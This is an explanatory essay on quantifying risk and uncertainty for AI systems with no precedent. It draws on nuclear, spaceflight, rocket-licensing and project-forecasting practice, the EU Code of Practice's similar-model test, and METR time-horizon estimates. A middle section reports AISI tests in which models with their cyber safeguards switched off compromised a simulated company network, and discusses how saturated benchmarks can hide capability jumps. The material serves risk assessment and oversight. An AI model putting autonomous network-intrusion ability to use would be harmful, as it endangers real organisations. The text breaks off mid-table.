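# Estimating risk from AI systems that have no precedent, and how much uncertainty to add

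## What a risk estimate loses when a system has no precedent

Risk assessment means working out what harm something could do, and how likely that harm is, before people commit to it. Insurers do it for houses, regulators do it for medicines and nuclear reactors, and AI developers and governments have more recently started to do it for AI systems. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) breaks the same idea into three questions that risk analysts still use: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? An analyst answers them by listing scenarios and giving each one a probability and a consequence.

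Many of those probabilities come from counting. To estimate how likely a brick house is to burn down this year, an insurer looks up what happened to other brick houses. Those houses are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison with the new one. The share of them that burned in a year is the base rate. An estimate from counts can be wrong, so a careful analyst also gives a range. A 90% range is one the analyst thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the analyst is well calibrated, about nine in ten such ranges will contain the true value.

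The first AI system to do a particular job has no past cases of its own to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers, describes the evidence on AI risks as uneven. The evidence is robust for some harms that already happen, such as those from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities, assessors rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. An estimate based on these should be less certain than an insurer's estimate from past claims, but it is hard to decide how much less.

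### The grid example

In an invented example, a regional electricity company wants an AI agent to balance its power grid unattended, keeping supply equal to demand from second to second by telling power stations to produce more or less. No AI agent has done this job before. The company's board asks how likely the agent is to cause a major outage in its first year, and will tolerate a 5% chance. The agent's builders have run it in a simulator and estimate the chance at 3%, with a 90% range from 1% to 9%.

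A range around a probability can look odd, since the outage will either happen or not. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by keeping two words apart. A frequency is what counting would show: if a thousand companies like this one each switched on an agent like this one, how many would have a major outage in the first year? A probability is a degree of belief. The builders, then, are 90% confident that the frequency lies between 10 and 90 in a thousand. (Some statisticians and philosophers doubt that a belief about a one-off event deserves a number at all.)

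### Chance and lack of knowledge

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses a die to separate two kinds of uncertainty. When a die is known to be balanced, each face has a probability of one in six, but nobody can predict the next throw, however many throws they have watched. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty, or chance. If the die may be loaded, there is also epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, because the probabilities themselves are in doubt. Watching a few hundred throws would greatly reduce this uncertainty.

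The grid example involves both kinds of uncertainty. Even someone who knew the agent's true outage frequency could not say whether this particular year would be a bad one. But nobody knows that frequency, and for AI this lack of knowledge is the larger problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to it. There is little history to draw on, and developers have no blueprint to consult because they do not design the inner workings of these systems part by part.

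The line between the two sorts is less firm than in the die example. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that what counts as irreducible noise usually depends on the model an analyst has chosen, and that a richer model can explain some of it. For example, surges in electricity demand look random until the model includes a weather forecast.

A second complication matters more for new systems. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data removes lack of knowledge depends on where the data comes from. In Young's example, a hidden coin decides what happens in situation B but has no influence on situation A. A forecaster who must predict B learns nothing about the coin from a million records of A, but a single observation of B reveals how it landed. If only a small share of the records come from B, the number of records needed grows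 in inverse proportion to that share.

A first deployment very often moves a system from the conditions it was tested in to different ones. Suppose an agent's behaviour in an ice storm depends on something its simulator does not reproduce. Another million simulated hours might persuade the builders to narrow their range of risk estimates, but would teach them nothing more about ice storms. Young found a version of this problem in machine learning. Engineers often train several networks separately and use the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty, but that disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same.

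### What can be missing

"Lack of knowledge" is still too broad a label to act on. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) divide it into three kinds in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, estimates the chance of an accident from chains of smaller failures. The analysts may lack a number for the calculation, a tested model of how some failure happens, or a complete list of what could happen. Drouin and colleagues treat these gaps differently, though they acknowledge that the boundary between an uncertain number and an uncertain model is blurry.

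Sometimes a risk estimate lacks only a failure rate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient. They lack only the share of patients who will suffer it at a given dose. A clinical trial can measure that share, and until the results are in, doctors can use the record of similar drugs. Ordinary statistics will then give a sensible range.

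Analysts sometimes lack an agreed model of how a part fails. In one common type of nuclear reactor, seals keep cooling water from leaking out around the pumps. Drouin and colleagues give the failure of these seals when they lose their own cooling as a case where there are several models and none is clearly right. Counting pumps that run normally would not show which model is right, so analysts repeat the risk calculation under different assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the seals need to be tested without cooling.

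AI systems have this gap throughout. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) contrasts them with a power network. An analyst can divide the network into generators, transformers and breakers, map how they connect, and combine their failure rates. A neural network does not divide into components this way. In the grid example, the company may therefore have decent figures for every breaker but none for the agent that operates them. The paper recommends estimating in broad bands, such as a factor of ten, when the evidence doesn't support precise probabilities.

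Early estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk were too low largely because analysts missed or underrated two ways it could fail. Before the Shuttle had lost a crew, one analysis put the risk of losing one at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. Another gave 1 in 35, and a limited study in 1985 gave 1 in 131. Hamlin (2011) recalculated the risk in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, using 30 years of flight experience. The result for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The two failures were hot gas leaking past a rubber seal in a booster, which destroyed *Challenger* on the 25th flight, and foam falling off the fuel tank and puncturing a wing, which destroyed *Columbia* in 2003.

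The hindsight figure comes from a model built after both accidents, so it may be too high. Even a figure a third as large would be well above the 1985 estimate. The successful flights had not been much of a warning either. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, there is about a one-in-eight chance of 24 safe flights in a row, and Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over that period because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

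Better estimates for the listed scenarios would not have fixed this. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of, then asking what probability to give it. Carpenter and colleagues think this gap is especially serious for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. They propose that some teams write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. This adds previously unimagined events to the list, but it cannot show when the list is complete.

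### How assessors compensate

One remedy is reference-class forecasting, which estimates a new case from the recorded outcomes of similar cases instead of from its own details. Project planners use it to predict cost overruns on railways and dams, and regulators and safety agencies use related methods for new technology. According to Paté-Cornell, the reactors in early US Navy submarines provided the best experience available to the designers of the first nuclear power plants. At NASA, Cross and Vesely observed in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets had failed much more often in early flights than probabilistic risk assessments predicted, because these assessments typically describe a mature vehicle. Cross and Vesely estimated the risk from historical launch records instead. Such records have the advantage of including failures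 from causes nobody had listed. The difficulty is choosing which cases count as similar. Old rockets are an obvious choice for a new rocket, but it is much less obvious what an unattended grid agent resembles.

Risk analysts who find no record close enough usually ask specialists for probabilities and ranges, using a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Paté-Cornell calls expert opinion both essential and controversial, and would use experts only for the parts of a problem where they have true experience. Nobody has experience of the whole of a first-of-a-kind system, so an analyst may also apply a novelty adjustment, which changes the estimate to account for the system's differences from earlier ones. Benjamin and colleagues offer a scale for this adjustment, drawn mostly from spaceflight. They would add an allowance about equal to the risk from known causes for a cautious new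 design, rising to nine times that risk for a radically new design built in a great hurry.

AI developers have come to rely on a third device, the safety margin. Several publish frontier safety frameworks, which are rules for testing their most capable models and acting on the results. A framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, so a developer may choose to act on a result below the level it believes to be dangerous. The margin is the distance between the two. Drouin and colleagues also leave whatever is missing from an incomplete list to safety margins and other methods. A margin can protect against a scenario that nobody has named, but someone still has to choose its size, and that choice is close to a guess without some idea of how large the errors are likely to be.

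### Widening a range and raising an estimate

Suppose an analyst distrusts the builders' estimate for the grid. The analyst could widen it, replacing their range with a broader one that has the same middle, to allow for errors the builders did not foresee. Widening suits errors that could go either way. For example, the simulator might make the agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Raising the estimate shifts the whole range upward. This suits an incomplete list of causes, because overlooked causes can only add outages. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) gives the total probability of failure as the probability from known causes plus the probability from unknown causes, minus their product. Subtracting the product avoids double-counting cases where both occur. If the probability from unknown causes equals the builders'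 3% for known causes, the total is 5.9%, nearly double the builders' figure.

| Estimate for the grid agent (invented numbers) | Middle | 90% range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the builders gave it | 3% | 1% to 9% | 3.7% |
| Widened | 3% | 0.5% to 18% | 5.4% |
| Doubled | 6% | 2% to 18% | 7.5% |

The average, or mean, weights each possible frequency by how strongly the analyst believes in it. It rises with widening even though the middle stays put, because the low end has only half a point to give up and the high end gains nine. (The figures assume a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape for small probabilities.)

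Whether the agent passes therefore depends on which number the board compares with its 5% limit. If the board uses the median, the widened estimate passes, and widening it further would never make it fail. If it uses the average, as Drouin and colleagues say many nuclear guidelines do, widening alone is enough to stop the project. If it uses the top of the range, it would reject even the builders' own estimate, and it could not distinguish the widened estimate from the doubled one.

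## Checking whether an AI system really has no precedent

When a company calls an AI system the first of its kind, it usually means the system as a whole, and most of the parts will have a history. Before adding uncertainty to the 3% estimate in the grid example, an assessor should find out which parts are new, since the others have records to count. The assessor could err by relying on a predecessor that resembles the new system less than it seems to, or by discarding a useful record in the belief that nothing comparable exists.

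### The EU's test for a similar model

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (July 2025), includes a written test for the first mistake. AI developers who sign the code can use it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers what the Act calls systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most capable models. According to the European Commission, only a small number of developers have such models. These developers must always consider four systemic risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

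The test compares a new model with an older "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter appeared. A later model qualifies if its developer has completed the full risk assessment, judged the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The developer making the comparison must also know the reference model well. Under the code, a developer that built both models is presumed to meet this condition. Any other developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

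Being on the market in July 2025 is a fairly weak qualification, because models that never went through the code's full assessment can meet it. The main evidence that these models are safe may therefore be that no problems with them are known.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if it meets three conditions. First, the developer has looked for risks in the new model and foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date, quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially worse, and has no other reason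 to think the risk is worse.

Developers apply the test to each risk separately. A model could pose nearly the same manipulation risk as its predecessor but an unprecedented cyberattack risk. This approach to novelty is sensible in general, because whether a system is unprecedented depends on which harm is being assessed.

Such comparisons are less reliable when a developer knows less about a rival's model than about its own, as it may, and every benchmark score contains some measurement error. Samwald and colleagues therefore require "a sufficiently wide safety margin" when the developer judges the scores, the differences and its own knowledge of the reference model, but they don't say how wide. The chapter has a separate, general safety margin for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin in the similarity test doesn't cover the scenario condition. If a developer fails to imagine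 a new way for the model to do harm, it will find no new scenario, and allowing for measurement error won't correct that.

If a model passes, its developer does not have to have independent evaluators test it before release, give them free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months. The developer must still do its own assessment and explain in its report why both models qualify. These exemptions save a lot of work on minor updates, but if a developer has misjudged the similarity, fewer outsiders will be able to notice.

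If the reference model loses the status that the newer model's pass depends on, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete every part of the assessment it skipped. A serious accident involving the reference model may require action sooner, because accidents with similar models are among the grounds for updating the newer model's report. Any assessor who bases an estimate on a predecessor could copy this rule by recording the predecessor and reopening the estimate if that system fails.

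The test does not appear to stop a developer from comparing each new model only with the last one that passed. Gains too small to matter individually could then add up over several versions. Comparing each version with the oldest reference model as well as the newest would catch this.

### Believing a case is unique when it is not

Planners and managers tend to make the opposite mistake of seeing their own project as one of a kind. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go over budget, and his colleagues call this uniqueness bias. They argue that people who think this way see little to learn from other projects, and so underestimate the risks of their own.

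Many projects that seem unique are new only to the people doing them. A city building its first metro, for example, can use other cities' metro records. The builders of the grid agent could correctly point out that no AI agent has balanced a grid unattended, but wrongly ignore decades of experience with simpler automatic controls that adjust power stations' output.

A project manager who ignores the record of similar projects is usually too optimistic, because that record is often bad. A risk assessor can also be too pessimistic, by adding a large novelty adjustment to a part of the system that has a good record. The EU's test does little to discourage this, since a developer that wrongly fails its own model only has to do the full assessment. That takes time and money, but it is probably the better mistake when the possible harm is severe. For the grid company, though, needless pessimism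 could mean abandoning an agent that would have prevented outages.

### When the next generation is unlike the last

Models from the same developer and product line can differ greatly in what they can do. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not compromise the network in any attempt, while the next generation succeeded in every run it completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost per success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute,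 wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and a setup error gave the successful models extra access at the start, so the results don't show how the public versions would perform against a real company. Still, the results show that one generation's failures can be a poor guide to how likely the next generation is to succeed.

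The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looked less abrupt on another test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested both models on attacking real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, called Elite.

Part of the reason may be that breaking into a network takes many steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attack. An easier AISI network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot retry would complete all 32 in about 3% of attempts (0.9³²). With a 99% success rate per step, it would complete them in about 72%. Real models can retry and find other routes, so these figures only illustrate how a moderate improvement in each step can turn a task that a model almost never finishes into one that it usually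 does.

An assessor who had seen Irregular's results would have correctly concluded that GPT-6 Astra failed the EU's score condition when compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. But that conclusion would not have shown how big the difference between the two models would be on a harder and longer task, which a risk estimate needs.

A model can also change a lot while keeping its name. Earlier in 2026, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In 3 of 10 attempts, this checkpoint solved a simulated network called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. An assessor who relies on a predecessor's test results should therefore check which version produced them.

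### When a model goes off the end of the scale

Sometimes test results show that a model's abilities are beyond what the testers can measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and it is saturated when models solve nearly all of them. Two models that both score close to 100% may differ greatly in ability. The same is true of models that both score zero, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on Irregular's Elite challenges.

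This matters for the EU's test because a new model can match the reference model on a saturated benchmark and still be far more capable. The code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which helps, but a benchmark can saturate quickly. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and that the first Astra models AISI tested solved it.

This problem is easy to see in the ranges that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes with its estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, although the model may finish it much faster. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

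METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is:

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and longer ones that it usually fails. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data show that *h* is large, but a wide range of values will fit about equally well.

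*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, in early 2026, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR noted in March 2026 that none of its tasks took a person more than 30 hours, so the top of that range comes from extending the curve well past the longest task.

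The evidence supports the bottom of the range better than the top. Cotra counted 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. An assessor could reasonably conclude that Opus 4.6 can do many day-long software tasks, but couldn't use these results to rule out week-long ones. The lopsided range is also a warning sign, because if the model's ability were well within what the tests cover, the results would limit the estimate from above as well as below.

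Adding harder tasks restores the upper limit temporarily. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The top of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By February, METR described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure.

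The published ranges also leave out some errors, because they mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the set. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR's analysis also treats the human times as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the ranges by 14%, and that taking account of people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The speed at which horizons double changes by less than 10% in every variation, so it is safer to use these figures to say how fast models are improving than to say what a particular model can do.

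Even a well-measured time horizon would be hard to extrapolate from. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises slowly or quickly beyond the longest tasks in the set.

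### Familiar and new parts of the grid agent

Suppose also that the grid agent runs on an AI model that has already been used for two years to advise the company's operators, who read each recommendation and decided whether to follow it. The EU's code covers general-purpose models, not the systems companies build from them, but an analyst can still use its questions to compare the agent with the advisory system.

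The benchmark scores are identical because the model is the same. The agent still fails the other two conditions, mainly because of what the company allows the model to do. It can send commands to power stations without approval, which is a difference in access, and it can cause an outage before anyone has noticed a problem, which is a new scenario.

Samwald and colleagues list possible sources of risk, several of which apply here: unreliable performance, access to critical infrastructure, the amount of human oversight, and interactions with other AI systems. Using this list, the analyst asks the builders to split their 3% figure according to the records it is based on.

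| Cause of a major outage (invented numbers) | Evidence | Middle | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakers, lines or transformers fail | Decades of maintenance records | 0.3% | 0.25% to 0.35% |
| The agent makes a mistake in ordinary conditions | Two years of advice to operators | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| The agent makes a mistake in unusual conditions | Simulator only | 2.5% | 0.7% to 8.5% |
| Any of these | | 3% | 1% to 9% |

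Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from how the agent behaves in unusual conditions. Even if the company knew the exact rates of equipment failures and ordinary mistakes, the total would still range from about 1% to 9%, so another year of maintenance records would barely help with this decision.

The two years of advice don't help much with unusual conditions either. They include only two ice storms, and human operators were in charge during both. The simulator has a saturation problem as well, because the agent gets through the simulator's worst storm in every run, so the builders have not found a storm that it can't handle. There are also no records of how the agent would react to a neighbouring company's agent, because no neighbour has one yet.

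The risk estimate for a system that is the first of its kind doesn't always need a wide range. Suppose old equipment accounted for 2.5 percentage points of the 3%, the agent's mistakes in unusual conditions accounted for only 0.3, and each cause had the same proportional uncertainty as before. The agent would still have no precedent, but the range for the total would be only about 2.5% to 4%.

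## Borrowing a failure rate from other first attempts

Nearly all of the uncertainty about the grid agent comes from unusual conditions, which the company has tested only in a simulator. The company can use reference-class forecasting to borrow a failure rate from other systems that were new when people first relied on them. Project planners have used this method for two decades.

A planner first picks a class of past projects similar enough to the new one to be informative and numerous enough to give useful statistics. The planner then collects the outcomes of all of them, including the bad ones, and places the new project within that distribution. In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI did this for the UK Department for Transport, using 46 past rail projects. About half had gone over budget by 40% or more, and about a fifth by 57% or more. If engineers price a new railway at £100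 million, a budget of £140 million therefore has roughly an even chance of being enough, and £157 million has about a four-in-five chance. The engineers' knowledge of this particular railway affects the forecast only through their original £100 million estimate.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They argued that people forecast from the details of a case and neglect the record of similar cases, even when they know it. Kahneman later described a team he belonged to that took eight years to write a school course on decision-making. Its members had guessed 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman asked a colleague with long experience of such projects how similar teams had done, the colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, yet moments earlier he had made the same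 optimistic guess as everyone else.

Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away what they knew about the case. They gave a formula for how far to trust it:

corrected estimate = class average + *c* × (expert's estimate − class average)

The factor *c* runs from 0, when the expert can't tell good cases from bad ones, to 1, when the expert always can. In their example, a publisher's expert expects a book to sell 15,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Shown two manuscripts, the expert picks the better seller 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so *c* is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 11,000, or 10,600 copies. For a system that is the first of its kind, there is rarely evidence that the expert can beat guessing, which is a reason to stay close to the class average.

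### Cost adjustments and whether they work

The UK Treasury adopted a simpler version in 2003, when it told officials to increase their cost estimates to correct for optimism. The guidance drew on the engineering firm Mott MacDonald's review of 50 large public projects. The starting adjustment was 24% for a standard building, 51% for a non-standard one and 200% for projects that develop new equipment or software. Officials could reduce the adjustment as they showed they had dealt with particular risks.

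Such adjustments can still be too small. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost £320 million, including a reserve. Consultants using Flyvbjerg's figures put the budget needed for 80% confidence at about £400 million. The line that opened in 2014, on a changed route, cost £776 million. Some of the difference is inflation, and one project can't refute an 80% forecast, but it shows how far costs can exceed the 80% budget.

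Comparisons across many forecasts provide better evidence. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with common alternatives on data from real projects. Reference-class forecasts were the most accurate for both cost and duration. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events. A short training course made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. The course taught several techniques, so we can't attribute the whole gain to base rates, but forecasters who mentioned comparison classes in their explanations tended to be more accurate.

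Both studies involved fairly common outcomes and reference classes with many members. They give good reason to start with a base rate, but they don't show how well the method works for a rare disaster in a system that has few similar systems to compare it with.

### The rule for a rocket with no record

US launch regulators have a problem closer to the grid company's. A failing rocket can drop debris on people, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needs a failure probability before it licenses a launch, even for a rocket that has never flown. Since March 2026, a single set of rules called Part 450 has covered all of its launch licensing, according to the FAA (2026).

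Under these rules, the estimate for a vehicle with fewer than two flights depends on what happened to other vehicles, even if its first flight succeeded. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required operators to account for all previous launches of vehicles "developed and launched in similar circumstances", and the requirement has barely changed since. The current version adds vehicles that reenter the atmosphere.

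In October 2000, the FAA proposed assigning every rocket a 31% chance of failure on each of its first 15 flights and a 10% chance on each of the next 15. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) called this method rigid and offered a more flexible one. The guide drew on a study of launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002, which found that the results of a new rocket's first two launches depended greatly on the developer's experience. Developers that had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. Developers counted as experienced if they had at least one earlier rocket with a demonstrated failure probability of 33% or less.

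Because the samples are small, the guide replaces the raw rates of 73% and 28% with the upper ends of their 60% confidence intervals, roughly 86% and 40%. That leaves about a 20% chance that each true rate is higher still. Regulators rarely state exactly how much to add for thin data, as this guide does. Independent reviewers found that parts of the method did not meet classical statistical standards, but also that there was too little relevant data for anyone to meet them fully.

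The FAA published draft guidance for the current rule in August 2025, according to its *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025). Under the draft, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, an operator has to assemble a class of similar vehicles and defend that choice, rather than use a fixed probability of failure. The draft gives an example using the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, sorted by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new.

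| First two flights of a new rocket | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 guide: no earlier successful launch | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| 2005 guide: experienced developer | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| 2025 draft: all new operators | 19 of 67 | 28% |
| 2025 draft: "high" group | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| 2025 draft: "medium" group | 4 of 27 | 15% |
| 2025 draft: "low" group | 5 of 26 | 19% |

The "high" group clearly differs from the other two, so the FAA considers that split meaningful. The "medium" and "low" groups overlap too much to justify separate categories, and the "low" group failed slightly more often than the "medium" one. Under the draft, any split also needs a logical reason behind it. An analyst who searched long enough might find that every fourth flight did unusually badly, but would have no reason to expect the pattern to continue.

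Experience still matters a great deal, provided that analysts define it sensibly. The FAA told operators that manufacturer experience "makes a big difference", according to the slides for its *Flight Safety Analysis (FSA) Workshop #2* (2024). *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) describes November 2026 proposals to change the rules on when operators must be ready to abort a flight and how they calculate casualties. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA plans a broader overhaul of launch licensing in 2027.

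A rocket with a 71% probability of failure may still be allowed to fly, because the FAA combines that probability with the likely harm to the public, which can be small if the rocket flies over empty ocean. Under the draft, operators of certain simple reentry capsules can skip the estimate and instead calculate the danger as if each kind of failure were certain to happen in every phase of flight where it could. The total probability then exceeds 100%, which is impossible but errs on the safe side.

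The grid company could likewise assume that the agent will at some point send the worst command it can, and check whether the grid's protective equipment would prevent a major outage. If it would, the company hardly needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, but otherwise it still needs to estimate that rate.

### Why engineering models came out too low

Engineers can also calculate a new rocket's failure probability from the failure rates of its parts, but Cross and Vesely found these estimates too low for early flights because they describe a mature vehicle. By the time a vehicle is mature, it has flown often enough for its makers to find and fix most of its design and assembly mistakes. A new rocket still has those mistakes, and the parts' failure rates mostly don't account for them, since each part can work as intended even when the design is wrong.

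Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, in June 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked reliably on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and one of the resulting numbers was too large for the space set aside for it in the software. The main guidance unit shut down, and so did the backup, which ran the same software. An engineer estimating the risk beforehand could have counted the software's years of faultless operation and multiplied the two units' failure rates as if they were independent, but both steps would have made the estimate worse.

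The FAA draft also notes that real reliability is typically far below what designers aim for until a system is very mature. Developers who fly early and learn from failures lose more vehicles at first than those who try to fix weaknesses before launch. Under the draft, operators may still estimate reliability from a vehicle's parts, but only if the results agree with the flight record of similar vehicles.

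The draft also lists changes that can make a vehicle's own record count for less or not apply at all. They include significantly upgrading a stage, assembling proven stages and a proven guidance system into a vehicle that has never flown as a whole, and switching from piloted to autonomous control. Minor changes, such as a new joint design or a refined guidance algorithm, don't have this effect. The grid company is making much the same switch to autonomous control, so under a rule like the FAA's, its two years of advice to operators would count for little.

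Operators can also give a past case a weight between 0 and 1. Under the draft, they should lower that weight when they know little about how similar the case is to their own. A successful test counts for less if the test conditions were milder than real flight.

When the record supports a range of values, the draft lets operators assume a more dangerous value within that range. In its example, each stage of a two-stage rocket accounts for 50% of failures, give or take 10 percentage points. At Vandenberg in California, the public is more exposed during the first stage, so the operator would assume that 60% of failures happen then. At Cape Canaveral, the second stage is more dangerous to the public, so the operator would assume that 60% happen in the second stage.

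### Estimating a rate from few or no failures

Borrowed records are often short, and a new system's own record is even shorter. Suppose the builders' simulator runs add up to 20 years of operation with no major outages (an invented figure, like the others in the grid example). Dividing outages by years gives an estimated risk of 0%, which isn't credible.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an alternative in the eighteenth century. After *k* failures in *n* trials, his rule estimates the chance of failure on the next trial as:

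(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule starts from an assumption, called a prior, that every failure rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Each year without a failure makes high rates less likely, because a high rate would probably have produced a failure by now. Averaging the rates, weighted by how likely each now is, gives the formula. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one of them a failure, so the estimate for the grid agent is 1/22, or 4.5%. In its 2005 guide, the FAA accepts this calculation for rockets with at least two flights. After two successes and no failures, the formula gives 25%, close to the 28% in the guide's table.

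A second version uses a prior named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys:

(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

The Jeffreys prior adds one imaginary trial, half of it a failure, so 20 trials without a failure give an estimate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. It gives more weight to failure rates near 0% and 100% than Laplace's prior does. Jeffreys designed it so that the answer would not depend on whether the analyst works with probabilities, odds or some other scale. The FAA's 2025 draft uses it to compare groups of rockets.

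An analyst who wants to avoid a prior can calculate an upper bound. If the true chance of an outage is *p* a year, the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The analyst raises *p* until that chance falls to 5%, which happens at:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 20 years without a major outage, the upper bound on the annual risk is 13.9%. An agent with that risk would have only a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding a major outage for that long. The bound is a limit on how dangerous the agent could plausibly be, so it should not replace the central estimate.

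Both averages are within the board's 5% limit, but the upper bound is nearly three times that limit. The builders would need 59 years without a failure to bring the bound below 5%, and simulated years count only for the conditions that the simulator reproduces.

### How the prior decides the answer

Laplace's estimate is nearly twice the Jeffreys estimate, although both use the same record. Whether more data would resolve the difference depends on the kind of data.

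| Record | Laplace | Jeffreys | Laplace divided by Jeffreys |
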